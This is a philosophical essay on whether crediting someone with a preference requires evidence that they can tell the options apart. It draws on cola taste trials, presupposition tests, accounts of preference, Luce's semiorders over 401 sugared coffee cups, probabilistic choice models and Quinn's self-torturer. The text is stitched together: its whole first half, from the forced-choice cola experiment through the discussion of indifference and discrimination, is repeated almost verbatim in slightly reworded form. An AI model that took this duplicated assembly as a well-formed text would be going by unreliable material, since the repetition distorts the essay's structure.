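# Does attributing a preference require evidence that the agent can tell the options apart?

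## What it means to prefer one thing and to tell two things apart

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee. Economists, psychologists and students of animal behaviour routinely attribute preferences to others, mostly based on what the others say or choose. Attributing a preference seems to assume that the chooser can tell the two things apart. A very simple experiment raises the question of whether it really does assume this, and the separate question of whether the person attributing the preference must provide evidence of the ability.

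An experimenter sets out two plain cups, one of cola A and one of cola B, and asks a subject to take one. The subject cannot abstain, which makes this a forced choice. They do this 20 times, with A on the left in ten of the trials. The subject takes A ten times and B ten times.

### Four readings of an even split

A taster who chooses each of two colas ten times may be indifferent: she tastes the difference and ranks them as equally good. She may taste the difference but not rank them at all, even as equals, which philosophers call incomparability; since she must take something, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. She may taste no difference, in which case the experimenter's labels, A and B, don't match any difference in her experience. Or she may always take the left-hand cup because it is nearer, and she ends up with ten of each because A was on the left in half the trials.

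The count fits all four readings, and more trials would not help much. They would rule out a slight leaning (someone who takes A 60% of the time still splits exactly 10 to 10 in about 12% of sessions), but a tally of 5,000 to 5,000 would still fit all four. The experimenter needs instead to record which side the subject took, add a small bonus such as a coin beside one cup, and run a difference test, which checks whether a subject can tell two things apart, whatever she thinks of them.

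| Reading | Side taken | Coin beside one cup | Difference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No steady side | Takes the cup with the coin | Passes |
| Incomparability | No steady side | Often ignores the coin | Passes |
| Inability to discriminate | No steady side | Takes the cup with the coin | Fails |
| Choice by position | Same side throughout | Keeps to her side if the coin is small | May pass or fail |

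The coin works because when a subject likes two options equally, any improvement to one makes it the preferred option. When the subject has no ranking of the options, a small improvement to one need not make it preferred. But the coin does not distinguish a subject who likes both colas equally from one who cannot tell them apart, because both take the money.

Now suppose she takes A 15 times and B 5 times, and that the experimenter tossed a coin before each trial to decide which cup went on the left. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 picks, 43,400 contain at least 15 picks of the same cola. About one person in 24 would therefore produce a split at least this lopsided, either way, even if the colas made no difference to them, so the result is only decent evidence that they make a difference to her. A habit of taking the left cup would explain the split no better than luck, because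 the coin decided which cola was on the left. Designers of other tests vary location for the same reason. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), a set of test scenes for machines modelled on infant studies, an agent keeps moving to one of two objects while the locations of both vary widely, so an onlooker has grounds to credit it with a preference for the object rather than the location.

So the subject probably responds to something about the A cups, but we can't tell from the tally what it is. It could be the taste, the fizz, the temperature of the bottle, or a nod from an experimenter who likes A. In *Rational Causes*, a doctoral thesis on preference in the social sciences, Grüne distinguishes preferences between concrete options from preferences between abstract aspects, and argues that we can infer only the concrete kind directly from observed behaviour. Preferring this cup to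 that one is concrete, while preferring sweeter to less sweet is abstract. The abstract preference is the one that would predict what she does with a third cola.

If a subject reliably chooses A more often than B, that is some evidence that it can tell the two apart. An even split provides no such evidence, so doubts about whether the subject can tell the options apart are a bigger problem for claims of indifference than for claims of preference.

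### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent and compare one item with another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that psychologists take a desire, by contrast, to have a single object. A thirsty woman can want cola A without considering a second drink, so the question of whether she can tell two drinks apart need not arise.

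Logicians write X ≻ Y for strict preference (X ranks above Y) and X ∼ Y for indifference (X and Y rank as equally good). They usually count four properties as part of the meaning of these terms. Nobody who prefers X to Y also prefers Y to X; if X ∼ Y, then Y ∼ X; everything ranks equally with itself (X ∼ X); and nobody both prefers X to Y and is indifferent between them. A ranking is complete if X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X or X ∼ Y holds for every pair. If none of these holds for a pair, X and Y are incomparable.

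Gaps in a ranking have different causes, and the encyclopedia sorts them by how they might close. Some can close in only one way once the agent learns or reflects more; the cola drinker may only need a few more sips. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Others may never close, as with someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. That person can easily tell pyramids from pandas, so being unable to rank two options is different from being unable to tell them apart.

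To discriminate between two things is to respond differently to them because of a difference between them. The response can be a choice, a word or a pressed button. A discriminative capacity is the ability to do this for two given things, by a given means (the senses, a description, an inference) and under given conditions. For example, a woman who cannot tell A from B in plain cups can tell them apart by the labels on the bottles. Differences can also be too small for anyone to notice.

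An observer infers a stated preference from what an agent says, and a revealed preference from what the agent chooses when the choice has consequences. The two can differ. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines a man who talks at length about composers and concertos while his listening record shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observer can treat an agent's answer as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind.

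Economists have several ways to build a ranking from choices. The simplest counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent chose X from some set that also contained Y, and counts the two as equal if this holds in both directions. In repeated trials with the colas, this rule yields indifference whether the split is 10 to 10 or 15 to 5, because she took each cola at least once when the other was there. An experimenter who relies on this rule adopts one of the four readings by definition, without finding out which is right.

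### The negation test

Linguists test what a sentence takes for granted, as opposed to what it asserts, by denying the sentence and checking which implications remain. "Anna has stopped smoking" and "Anna has not stopped smoking" both leave a hearer thinking that Anna used to smoke, so her past smoking is a presupposition.

Saying that a man at a fruit stall prefers the red apple to the green one suggests that he can tell red from green. Saying that he does not care which he gets suggests the same, since one pictures him looking from one apple to the other and shrugging. This shared suggestion is the main reason for thinking that preference and indifference both presuppose an ability to tell the options apart.

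The test is weaker here than it looks. The denial of "he prefers the red apple" is "he does not prefer the red apple", not "he does not care which". That denial is true of a man who prefers the green one, ranks them equally or has no ranking. It also seems true of a colour-blind man to whom the apples look alike, and a speaker can add "because he can't tell them apart" to explain why. This does not refute the claim, because denials often cancel presuppositions ("Anna has not stopped smoking, she never started"). But it suggests that the test detects what hearers normally assume, and they may assume it only because most people at fruit stalls can tell red from green.

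"He prefers the red apple but cannot tell it from the green one" sounds like a mistake without further context. It makes sense if he is colour-blind, has learned that red apples are sweeter, and asks the stallholder to pick one out. He then distinguishes the apples by description and with help, though not by eye. Anyone who wants to make discrimination a condition of preference therefore has to say by what means, because telling the apples apart by any means at all is a far easier condition to meet than telling them apart by looking.

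### Two requirements

The idea that preference requires the ability to tell options apart can mean two things. The constitutive requirement is that an agent has no preference or indifference between two things it cannot tell apart. The evidential requirement is that nobody is justified in attributing a preference or indifference to an agent without evidence that it can tell the options apart.

One can accept the constitutive requirement and reject the evidential one. A greengrocer who hears "the red one, please" credits the customer with a preference without testing his eyes. Perhaps the customer could not have that preference if he could not tell the apples apart, but the greengrocer may still be entitled to attribute it, because he may presume that ordinary people have ordinary abilities until something goes wrong. This position is somewhat strained, because if preferring entails being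 able to discriminate, anyone entitled to assert the preference should also be entitled to assert the ability. But the greengrocer can be entitled to assert the ability by default, without evidence for it. That default covers adult customers, but it is hard to see why it would cover a newborn or a crab.

An agent may also prefer one thing to another while being unable to tell them apart. Suppose a man who has preferred coffee to tea for thirty years has a heavy cold, and today, blindfolded, he cannot tell which he is drinking. Most people would say that he still prefers coffee. If an experimenter gives him 20 cups today, gets an even split and records "indifferent", she has made a mistake that she could have avoided by first checking whether he could taste anything. So evidence that he can tell the drinks apart matters for interpreting his choices, even though he keeps his preference when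 he can't. A defender of the constitutive requirement can reply that he still has the capacity and the cold only masks it. That seems right, but it weakens the requirement, because he now needs to be able to tell the drinks apart only under some conditions, not necessarily those of the test.

The constitutive requirement also combines a claim about preference with a claim about indifference, and the claim about preference is much safer. *Partial Awareness* (2018), a formal treatment of agents who lack the concepts for some features of the world, includes an axiom that an agent can value two objects differently only if she is aware of something that distinguishes them. This is the constitutive requirement for strict preference in mathematical form. But the axiom counts against the requirement for indifference, because it assigns the same value to two objects that are alike in every respect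 the agent can articulate. Under a further axiom, someone who knows that classical and quantum computers differ, but has no idea how, also values them equally. In the ordinary logic of preference, too, indifference holds in the limiting case X ∼ X, where there is no difference to detect.

Someone who cannot tell two options apart is not necessarily indifferent between them. A function that assigns values to objects will give the same number to two objects under one description, even if the agent has never compared them. The woman who cannot taste the difference between A and B has, as far as she can tell, one drink and one opinion of it. We could call that indifference between A and B, or deny that she has any attitude towards the pair. The denial seems more natural if indifference is a ranking and not just the absence of a preference, though I know of no argument in the formal models that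 requires it.

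## What it means to prefer one thing and to tell two things apart

A preference is a comparative attitude, so to prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee. Economists, psychologists and students of animal behaviour usually attribute preferences to others based on what those others say or choose. Attributing a preference seems to presuppose that the chooser can tell the options apart. Whether it does is a separate question from whether the person attributing the preference must provide evidence of that ability.

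An experimenter sets out two plain cups, one of cola A and one of cola B, and asks a subject to take one. The subject cannot abstain, so this is a forced choice. They run 20 trials, with A on the left in ten. The subject takes A ten times and B ten times.

### Four readings of an even split

A taster who chooses each of two colas ten times in twenty trials may be indifferent, meaning that she tastes the difference and ranks them as equally good. She may taste the difference but have no ranking of them, even as equals, which philosophers call incomparability. Because she has to choose, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. She may taste no difference, in which case the experimenter's labels correspond to nothing in her experience. Or she may always take the left-hand cup because it is nearer, which produces ten choices of each because each cola was on the left in half the trials.

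The count fits all four readings. More trials would rule out a slight leaning (someone who takes A 60% of the time still splits exactly 10 to 10 in about 12% of sessions), but even a tally of 5,000 to 5,000 would fit all four. The experimenter also needs to record which side the subject took, see how she chooses when a small bonus such as a coin is laid beside one cup, and run a difference test, which checks whether she can tell two things apart, regardless of what she thinks of them.

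| Reading | Side taken | Coin beside one cup | Difference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | No steady side | Takes the cup with the coin | Passes |
| Incomparability | No steady side | Often ignores the coin | Passes |
| Inability to discriminate | No steady side | Takes the cup with the coin | Fails |
| Choice by position | Same side throughout | Keeps to her side if the coin is small | May pass or fail |

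The coin works because any improvement to one of two equally valued options makes the subject prefer it. If the subject has no ranking of the options, a small improvement to one need not make it preferred. But the coin doesn't distinguish a subject who likes both colas equally from one who can't tell them apart, since both choose the option with the money.

Now suppose she takes A 15 times and B 5 times, and the experimenter randomised the sides before each trial. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 picks, 43,400 contain at least 15 picks of the same cola. A person to whom the colas made no difference would therefore produce a split at least this lopsided with a probability of about 0.04, so the result is only decent evidence that they make a difference to her. A habit of taking the left cup explains the split no better than luck does, because A's side was random. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark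 (BIB)* (2021), a set of scenes for testing machines, modelled on infant studies, varies location for the same reason. In it, an agent keeps moving to one of two objects while both appear in widely varying places, which gives an onlooker grounds to credit the agent with a preference for the object rather than for a place.

So the subject probably responds to something about the A cups, but the tally doesn't show what. It could be the taste, the fizz, the temperature of a bottle that stood nearer the door, or a nod from an experimenter who likes A. In *Rational Causes*, a doctoral thesis on preference in the social sciences, Grüne distinguishes preferences between concrete options from preferences between abstract aspects, and argues that observers can derive only the concrete kind from behaviour. Here the concrete preference is for this cup over that cup, and an abstract one might be for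 sweeter over less sweet. We would need to know the abstract preference to predict what she does with a third cola.

If a subject reliably chooses A more often, that is therefore some evidence that it can tell the options apart. An even split provides no such evidence, so doubts about whether the subject can tell the options apart are a bigger problem for claims of indifference than for claims of preference.

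### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent and compare one item with another. Psychologists, by contrast, take a desire to have a single object, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes. A thirsty woman can want cola A without considering a second drink, so the question of whether she can tell two drinks apart need not arise.

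Logicians write X ≻ Y for strict preference (X ranks above Y) and X ∼ Y for indifference (X and Y rank as equally good). They usually count four properties as part of the meaning of these terms: if X ≻ Y, then Y ≻ X is false; if X ∼ Y, then Y ∼ X; X ∼ X for every X; and X ≻ Y and X ∼ Y are never both true. A ranking is complete if X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X or X ∼ Y holds for every pair. If none of these holds for a pair, the two options are incomparable.

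Gaps in a ranking have different causes, and the encyclopedia sorts them by how they might close. Some close in just one way once the agent learns or reflects more; the cola drinker may only need a few more sips. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet decides among them. Still others may never close, as with someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She can easily tell pyramids from pandas, so being unable to rank two options does not mean being unable to tell them apart.

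To discriminate between two things is to respond differently to them because of a difference between them. The response can be a word or a pressed button and need not be a choice. A discriminative capacity is an ability to do this for two given things, by a given means (the senses, a description or an inference) and under given conditions. These qualifications matter because a woman who cannot tell A from B in plain cups can tell them apart by the labels on the bottles, and some differences are too small for anyone to notice.

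An observer infers a stated preference from what an agent says, and a revealed preference from what the agent chooses when the choice has consequences. The two can diverge. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose listening record shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observer can treat what an agent says either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind.

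The simplest way economists build a ranking from choices is to count X as at least as good as Y if the agent chose X from some set that also contained Y. They count the two as equal if the agent also chose Y from some set that contained X. Applied to repeated trials with the colas, this rule yields indifference whether the split is 10 to 10 or 15 to 5, since in both cases she took each cola at least once when the other was there. An experimenter who relies on this rule has settled by definition which of the four readings is right, rather than finding it out.

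### The negation test

Linguists identify what a sentence takes for granted, as opposed to what it asserts, by negating the sentence and checking what it still implies. "Anna has stopped smoking" and "Anna has not stopped smoking" both suggest that Anna used to smoke, so her past smoking is a presupposition.

Saying that a man at a fruit stall prefers the red apple to the green one suggests that he can tell red from green. Saying that he does not care which he gets suggests the same, since one pictures him looking from one apple to the other and shrugging. This shared suggestion is a large part of why both preference and indifference seem to presuppose an ability to discriminate.

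The test is weaker here than it looks, because the denial of "he prefers the red apple" is "he does not prefer the red apple", not "he does not care which". That denial is true of a man who prefers the green apple, a man who ranks them level and a man with no ranking. It also seems true of a colour-blind man to whom the apples look alike, and a speaker can even add "because he can't tell them apart" as the explanation. Denials often cancel presuppositions ("Anna has not stopped smoking, she never started"), so this does not refute the claim. But it suggests that the test detects what hearers normally assume, and they may assume it only because most people at fruit stalls can tell red from green.

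"He prefers the red apple but cannot tell it from the green one" sounds like a mistake, but it makes sense if he is colour-blind, has learned that the red ones are sweeter, and asks the stallholder to pick one out. He distinguishes the apples by description and with help, though not by eye. Anyone who makes discrimination a condition of preference therefore has to say by what means the agent must tell the options apart, because "by some means or other" is a far easier condition to meet than "by looking".

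### Two requirements

The claim that preference requires the ability to tell options apart can mean two things. The constitutive requirement is that an agent has neither a preference nor indifference between two things it cannot tell apart. The evidential requirement is that nobody is justified in attributing a preference or indifference to an agent without evidence that it can tell the options apart.

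One can accept the constitutive requirement, that preferring one option requires being able to tell the options apart, and reject the evidential one, that attributing the preference requires evidence of this ability. A greengrocer who hears "the red one, please" credits the customer with a preference without testing his eyes. Perhaps the customer could not have the preference if he could not tell the apples apart, but the greengrocer may still be entitled to attribute it, because he may presume that ordinary people have ordinary abilities until something goes wrong. This position is under some strain, because if preferring entails being able to discriminate, anyone entitled to assert the preference should also be entitled to assert the ability. But the greengrocer can be entitled to assume the ability by default, without evidence of it. This default covers adult customers, but it is hard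 to see why it would cover a newborn or a crab.

An agent may also prefer one option while being unable to tell the two apart. Suppose a man who has preferred coffee to tea for thirty years has a heavy cold and, blindfolded, cannot tell which he is drinking. Most people would say that he still prefers coffee. An experimenter who offers him 20 blindfolded choices that day, gets an even split and records him as indifferent has made a mistake. Checking first whether he could taste anything would have prevented it. So evidence of discrimination matters for interpreting his choices, even though he keeps his preference when he cannot discriminate. A defender of the constitutive requirement can reply that the man still has the capacity and the cold only masks it. That seems right, but it loosens the requirement, since the agent now needs to be able to tell the options apart only under some conditions,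 which need not be those of the test.

The constitutive requirement also makes claims about both preference and indifference, and the claim about preference is much safer. *Partial Awareness* (2018), a formal treatment of agents who are unaware of some features of the world, includes an axiom that an agent's valuations of two objects cannot differ unless she is aware of something that distinguishes them. For strict preference, this is the constitutive requirement in mathematical form. For indifference, the axiom conflicts with the requirement, because two objects that are alike in every respect the agent can articulate receive the same value. Under a further axiom, even someone who knows that classical and quantum computers differ, but has no idea how, values them equally. The ordinary logic of preference also allows indifference without a detectable difference in the limiting case where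 an option is compared with itself, since X ∼ X holds.

Someone who cannot tell two options apart may not be indifferent between them. A function that assigns values to objects will give the same number to two objects that fall under the same description, whether or not the agent has ever compared them. The woman who cannot taste the difference between A and B has, from her point of view, one drink and one opinion of it. We can call this indifference between A and B, or we can deny that she has any attitude towards the pair. If indifference is a ranking, and not just the absence of a preference, it seems more natural to deny that she has one, though the formal models don't require this.

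### Three accounts of preference

How much either requirement demands depends on what a preference is, and on this philosophers and economists disagree.

On one account, a preference is a disposition to choose. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, attributes a plain version to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, on which a person prefers x to y if and only if she would choose x over y, given the opportunity. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) attacks the account but concedes that it keeps considerable influence among economists and has recently won new defenders among philosophers. If the account is right, strict preference meets the constitutive requirement almost by definition, because nobody can be disposed to choose A over B, wherever the cups are placed, without responding to some difference between them. The same choices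 are also the evidence that she can tell them apart. But if indifference is just a disposition to take either, the woman who cannot taste the difference is indifferent, and the constitutive requirement fails for indifference.

Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, denied that any action can demonstrate indifference. *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* (2005) opens with a passage in which he argues that "every choice signifies a definite preference". On this view, the cola drinker revealed 20 strict preferences and changed her mind at least once. *Choice and Indifference* (2010) counters that people do face decisions in which several actions are equally good, and that Rothbard's approach cannot account for them. The reply is convincing, and the cola example suggests a further objection. If every pick reveals a preference, then so does a pick by someone who cannot tell the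 options apart, and no tally of picks could ever be evidence against a preference.

In *Preferences*, Guala still treats preferences as dispositions, but ones that depend on beliefs. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, believes that Vesuvio is closed, and goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and goes there too. They make the same choice from opposite preferences. One could add a third diner who thinks the two names belong to one restaurant. His going to Bella Napoli would reveal nothing about how he ranks them. Guala nonetheless credits simple animals with preferences because experimenters can vary the drawbacks of an option and watch behaviour shift systematically. For example, hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. In that experiment, the evidence of preference is also evidence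 that the crabs can tell the shells apart. Had they left both shells equally readily, the experimenters would have faced the same problem as with the even split.

On another account, a preference is a mental state that causes choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be a total comparative evaluation, which means the agent compares two options on everything they think relevant. Grüne also treats preferences as causes, and illustrates why the cause matters with Hans, who visits his grandmother sometimes for her money and sometimes out of fondness. The visits look alike, so explaining today's visit requires knowing which motive caused it. The same is true of two subjects who both choose cola A, one for its taste and the other for its colour.

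If preferences are mental states, they can also concern things the agent will never choose between, such as which lottery prize she wins or how Paradise is laid out. So on this account the constitutive requirement, if it holds, is that the agent must represent the options as different in thought to rank them, but she need not be able to tell them apart by taste or sight. The evidential requirement becomes stricter, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An observer needs to know what the agent took the options to be before inferring much about her ranking from her choices.

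On a third account, an agent's preferences are whatever the best interpretation of her behaviour ascribes to her. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Don Ross both hold views close to this one. Davidson held that an interpreter must try to read "preferred to" as transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), much as one reads "longer than". Ross counts revealed preferences as real when they help explain and predict behaviour in ways that nothing else does. By that standard, if an agent never responds differently to two things, in word or deed, a preference between them explains and predicts nothing, and the interpreter should leave it out. This is close to the constitutive requirement, but it rests on what makes a good explanation and it allows exceptions. The colour-blind man does respond differently to the two apples, with the stallholder's help. Evidence that an agent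 can tell the options apart also doesn't have to come first, because the interpreter works out her beliefs, abilities and preferences together, from everything she does.

The accounts are closer on the question of what the options were. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) sides with those who read preference off behaviour, and argues that the usual objections do not defeat their view. But she grants that they must accept what she calls a limited mentalism about the agent's options. Moscati takes this to mean that theorists should define the options to fit how the decision maker represents them. This small concession matters a great deal for the colas, because if the subject cannot tell A from B, the experimenter's two options may have been one option for her, in which case the sheet records only that she took a cola 20 times. To read it as a record of choices between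 A and B, an observer needs some reason to think that she had two things to choose between, even if he regards a preference as nothing more than a pattern in what she picks.

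## Cups of coffee that differ by a hundredth of a sugar cube

Two drinks that a person cannot tell apart can't always be counted as one option. When drinks differ by small amounts, she may be unable to tell each drink from the next and still easily tell the first from the last. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the best-known example in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). As Suzuki (2010) quotes it in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, an experimenter finds a subject who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and then prepares 401 cups. Cup 0 holds one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup holds a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 holds five. Luce takes it as evident that the subject will be indifferent between any cup and the next. But she prefers cup 0 to cup 400, since the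 experimenter chose her for that preference.

Suppose a coffee drinker is indifferent between neighboring cups in a row of 401, where the sugar rises from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. If indifference were transitive, so that indifference between A and B and between B and C implied indifference between A and C, she would also be indifferent between one cube and five. Being the same option is transitive, so if each cup were the same option for her as the next, all the cups would be a single option and she could prefer none of them to any other. An experimenter therefore can't count a subject's options by testing them in pairs and merging every pair she fails to tell apart.

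### Armstrong's bread and cheese

The English economist W. E. Armstrong argued in 1939 that indifference is not transitive. *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha* (Aggio, 2025) traces the argument to his training in psychology at Cambridge. Armstrong was criticizing the consumer theory of John Hicks and Roy Allen, which grouped bundles of goods into sets within which the consumer is indifferent. He imagined replacing cheese with bread a little at a time. The consumer doesn't mind any single replacement, yet she ends up with a combination she likes more, or less, than the original. In 1950 he wrote that the only explanation that seemed to work was "based on the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind".

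Armstrong relied on the just noticeable difference from experimental psychology. Psychologists usually set it at the smallest increase that a subject identifies correctly 75% of the time, since guessing between two stimuli would be right 50% of the time. Aggio observes that Armstrong replaced this statistical threshold with an absolute one, so that a person always notices differences above a certain size and never notices smaller ones. According to Weber's law, a rule of thumb from the nineteenth century, the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the stimulus. A subject who needs 10% more sugar to notice would need ten extra steps at cup 0 and fifty at cup 400. Measuring sugar on a logarithmic scale would keep the threshold constant, but the examples below simply assume that it is the same for every cup.

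Whether Armstrong was right depends on what "indifference" means. If it means ranking two things as equally good, it should be transitive, just as being equally tall is. Since the subject prefers cup 0 to cup 400, there must then be at least one pair of neighbouring cups that she does not rank as equal, even though she can't tell any neighbours apart. So being unable to tell two cups apart does not always mean being indifferent between them in this sense. Armstrong and Luce use the word in a weaker sense, in which a person is indifferent whenever she prefers neither option, and this kind of indifference can fail to be transitive. Below, "tie" means indifference in the weaker sense.

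### Semiorders

Luce called a pattern of preferences with this kind of tie a semiorder. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced his axioms to three. For any options w, x, y and z:

1. x ≻ x is never true.
2. If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

The first axiom rules out preferring a thing to itself. Under the second, if a is preferred to b and c is preferred to d, then a is preferred to d, or c is preferred to b, or both. Under the third, if x is preferred to y and y to z, no fourth option can tie with both x and z. The axioms don't require ties to be transitive, but they do make preference transitive. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, the second axiom gives x ≻ z or y ≻ y, and the first rules out y ≻ y.

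Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when one can give each option a number u and choose a positive threshold δ such that

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Preferences with a threshold satisfy the second axiom. If x beats y and z beats w, the two gaps in u add up to more than 2δ. Swapping the losers leaves the total unchanged, so at least one of the new gaps must exceed δ. The third axiom holds because w splits a distance of more than 2δ into two parts, so at least one of them must exceed δ.

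In the coffee example, suppose each extra bit of sugar makes the subject like the cup slightly less, so that u(cup i) = −i, and let the threshold be 10 steps. Cups 0 and 10 tie, because a gap of 10 does not exceed 10. Cups 10 and 20 tie for the same reason. But cups 0 and 20 are 20 steps apart, so she prefers cup 0.

The threshold in this model applies to utility, or how much the subject values a cup, and only indirectly to taste. This distinction makes little difference with the sugar, which affects her choice only through its taste, but it matters a lot in other cases. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, point out that ties include both options too similar to tell apart and options that a person easily distinguishes and consciously judges equivalent. Options she can't rank at all also count as ties, because a tie is just the absence of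 a preference either way. A semiorder fitted to someone's choices is therefore no evidence of why she tied two things.

Thresholds also complicate the test of putting a coin beside one cup to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a person compares values only roughly, as she might with two holidays, she may treat them as tied even when one is worse by up to her threshold δ. A bonus added to the worse holiday is sure to break the tie only if it is worth more than 2δ, enough to make up the deficit and still leave a noticeable advantage. Someone who ignores a small bonus may therefore have no ranking of the holidays, or one too coarse for the bonus to matter.

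### Ranking two cups by means of a third

Cups 0 and 5 tie when compared directly, but an observer can use cup 12 to rank them. The subject prefers cup 0 to cup 12, while cup 5 ties with cup 12 because they are only seven steps apart. Cups 11, 13, 14 and 15 would also work. Even neighbouring cups can be ranked this way. For example, the subject prefers cup 0 to cup 11, but cup 1 ties with cup 11.

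Scott and Suppes define this indirect ranking for semiorders in general. Option x ranks at least as high as y if everything that beats x also beats y, and x beats everything that y beats. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive. For a subject who makes no mistakes, it puts all 401 cups in order, even though she ties 3,955 of the 80,200 possible pairs when she compares them directly. Argenziano and Gilboa accordingly count two options as equivalent only if they compare the same way with every third option, and no two of the cups meet that test.

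One can argue that she prefers cup 0 to cup 5, because some of her choices favour cup 0 over cup 5 and none favour the reverse. Against every other cup, cup 0 does at least as well as cup 5, and sometimes better. Anyone who thinks that preferences are whatever best explains and predicts behaviour has some reason to credit her with this one, because it predicts what happens when cup 12 appears. In a 1951 paper, Armstrong held that tied options can give a person different levels of welfare without her perceiving the difference. That would make cup 0 better for her, but it wouldn't follow that she prefers it.

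The opposite answer is that the procedure has only put the stimuli in order. A pair of scales with a stiff pivot might tip only when one pan is more than ten grams heavier than the other. A shopkeeper could use a third weight to find out which of two nearly equal weights is heavier, by the same reasoning that ranks cups 0 and 5, but nobody would say the scales had a preference. The ranking also depends on which other cups are available. Without cups 11 to 15, nothing separates cup 0 from cup 5, and it would be strange if pouring those cups away also removed her preference between the two. A defender can reply that it removes only the evidence for her preference.

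The second answer is better as long as the subject knows nothing about the comparisons with cup 12. When she is offered only cups 0 and 5, she has no tendency to take either and no thought that one is better. But she could work out the ranking, or hear it from the experimenter, and then ask for cup 0 because it is less sweet. Like the colour-blind man who asks the stallholder for a red apple, she would then have a preference, and she would be telling the cups apart by inference rather than by taste.

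### Discrimination as a matter of degree

No real subject notices every difference of eleven steps and misses every difference of ten. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had already proposed an account without a sharp threshold in the 1920s. The same stimulus produces a different sensation each time, and a person comparing two stimuli goes by the sensations of the moment. She picks the one that is better on average more often when the gap between the averages is larger relative to the spread of the sensations. Luce proposed another account in a 1959 book. Each option has a positive value v, and the chance that a person chooses x from a set is v(x) divided by the sum of the values of all the options in the set.

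The table applies these models to the coffee cups. It assumes that the subject chooses cup 0 over cup 10 in 75% of trials and, for Luce's rule, that the odds triple with every ten steps.

| Cup offered with cup 0 | Semiorder | Thurstone | Luce's 1959 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | Tie, no prediction | 53% | 53% |
| Cup 10 | Tie, no prediction | 75% | 75% |
| Cup 20 | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Cup 400 | 100% | Virtually 100% | All but 1 in 12 quintillion |

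On the two probabilistic models, she does discriminate between neighbouring cups, but so weakly that an experimenter would need about 2,700 trials to have a good chance of detecting it. Whether she "can" tell two cups apart then depends on the success rate one demands. The just noticeable difference is ten steps at a 75% success rate, about four at 60% and about twenty at 90%. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) explain in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* that one can define a separate semiorder for each rate, and that any pair ranked by a stricter semiorder is also ranked by the looser ones.

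These models don't specify the source of the variation. A subject could take cup 0 in 75% of trials because they always want the less sweet cup but often misjudge which it is, or because they taste the difference perfectly but want the sweeter cup a quarter of the time. The 75% rate alone can't distinguish poor discrimination from an unsteady preference. That requires a difference test, of the kind food companies run on their products.

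Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, combines Luce's two theories because each has a weakness. The semiorder doesn't predict what a person chooses when options tie. The 1959 rule gives every option, however bad, some chance of being chosen, which is why the subject in the table very occasionally takes five cubes. In Horan's model, the subject first discards any option that she clearly recognises as worse than another on offer, then chooses among the rest by the 1959 rule.

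Suppose she clearly recognises differences of more than ten steps, and the odds are as before. She takes cup 20 a quarter of the time when the choice is between cups 10 and 20. When cup 0 is also on offer, she discards cup 20, because cup 0 is clearly better, and takes cup 0 in 75% of trials and cup 10 in 25%. The 1959 rule on its own would give 69%, 23% and 8% for cups 0, 10 and 20. Horan proves that choices fit the two-stage model exactly when they satisfy two conditions from Luce's book. One restricts how the probabilities change when options leave the menu, and the other is a form of transitivity.

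Oddly, this means an observer can learn how much the subject values things only from pairs where her choice varies. She never takes cup 400 over cup 0, so that pair shows only which one she prefers. To compare their values, the observer has to multiply the odds along a chain of closer pairs where her choice varies, such as 0 and 10, then 10 and 20, up to 400. If she chose consistently on every pair, her choices would reveal only a ranking. "Discrimination" in Horan's sense also concerns value, so someone who never mistakes tea for coffee but drinks each half the time counts as discriminating between them imperfectly.

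### Paid to take one more step

Now suppose someone pays the subject a cent for each cup she moves up the line. She can't taste the step and she can use the cent, so she prefers cup 1 with one cent to cup 0, cup 2 with two cents to cup 1 with one, and so on. After 400 steps she has four dollars and a cup so sweet that she would gladly return the money to have cup 0 back. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a much grimmer case, the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and accepts a large payment for each increase in the current. He can't feel any single increase, but he ends up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start.

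This is harder to accept than Luce's example, where only indifference fails to be transitive. Here the strict preferences form a cycle, which no semiorder allows. Yet they follow from a rule that seems sensible enough, which is to choose by how the options feel when you can feel a difference and by the money when you can't.
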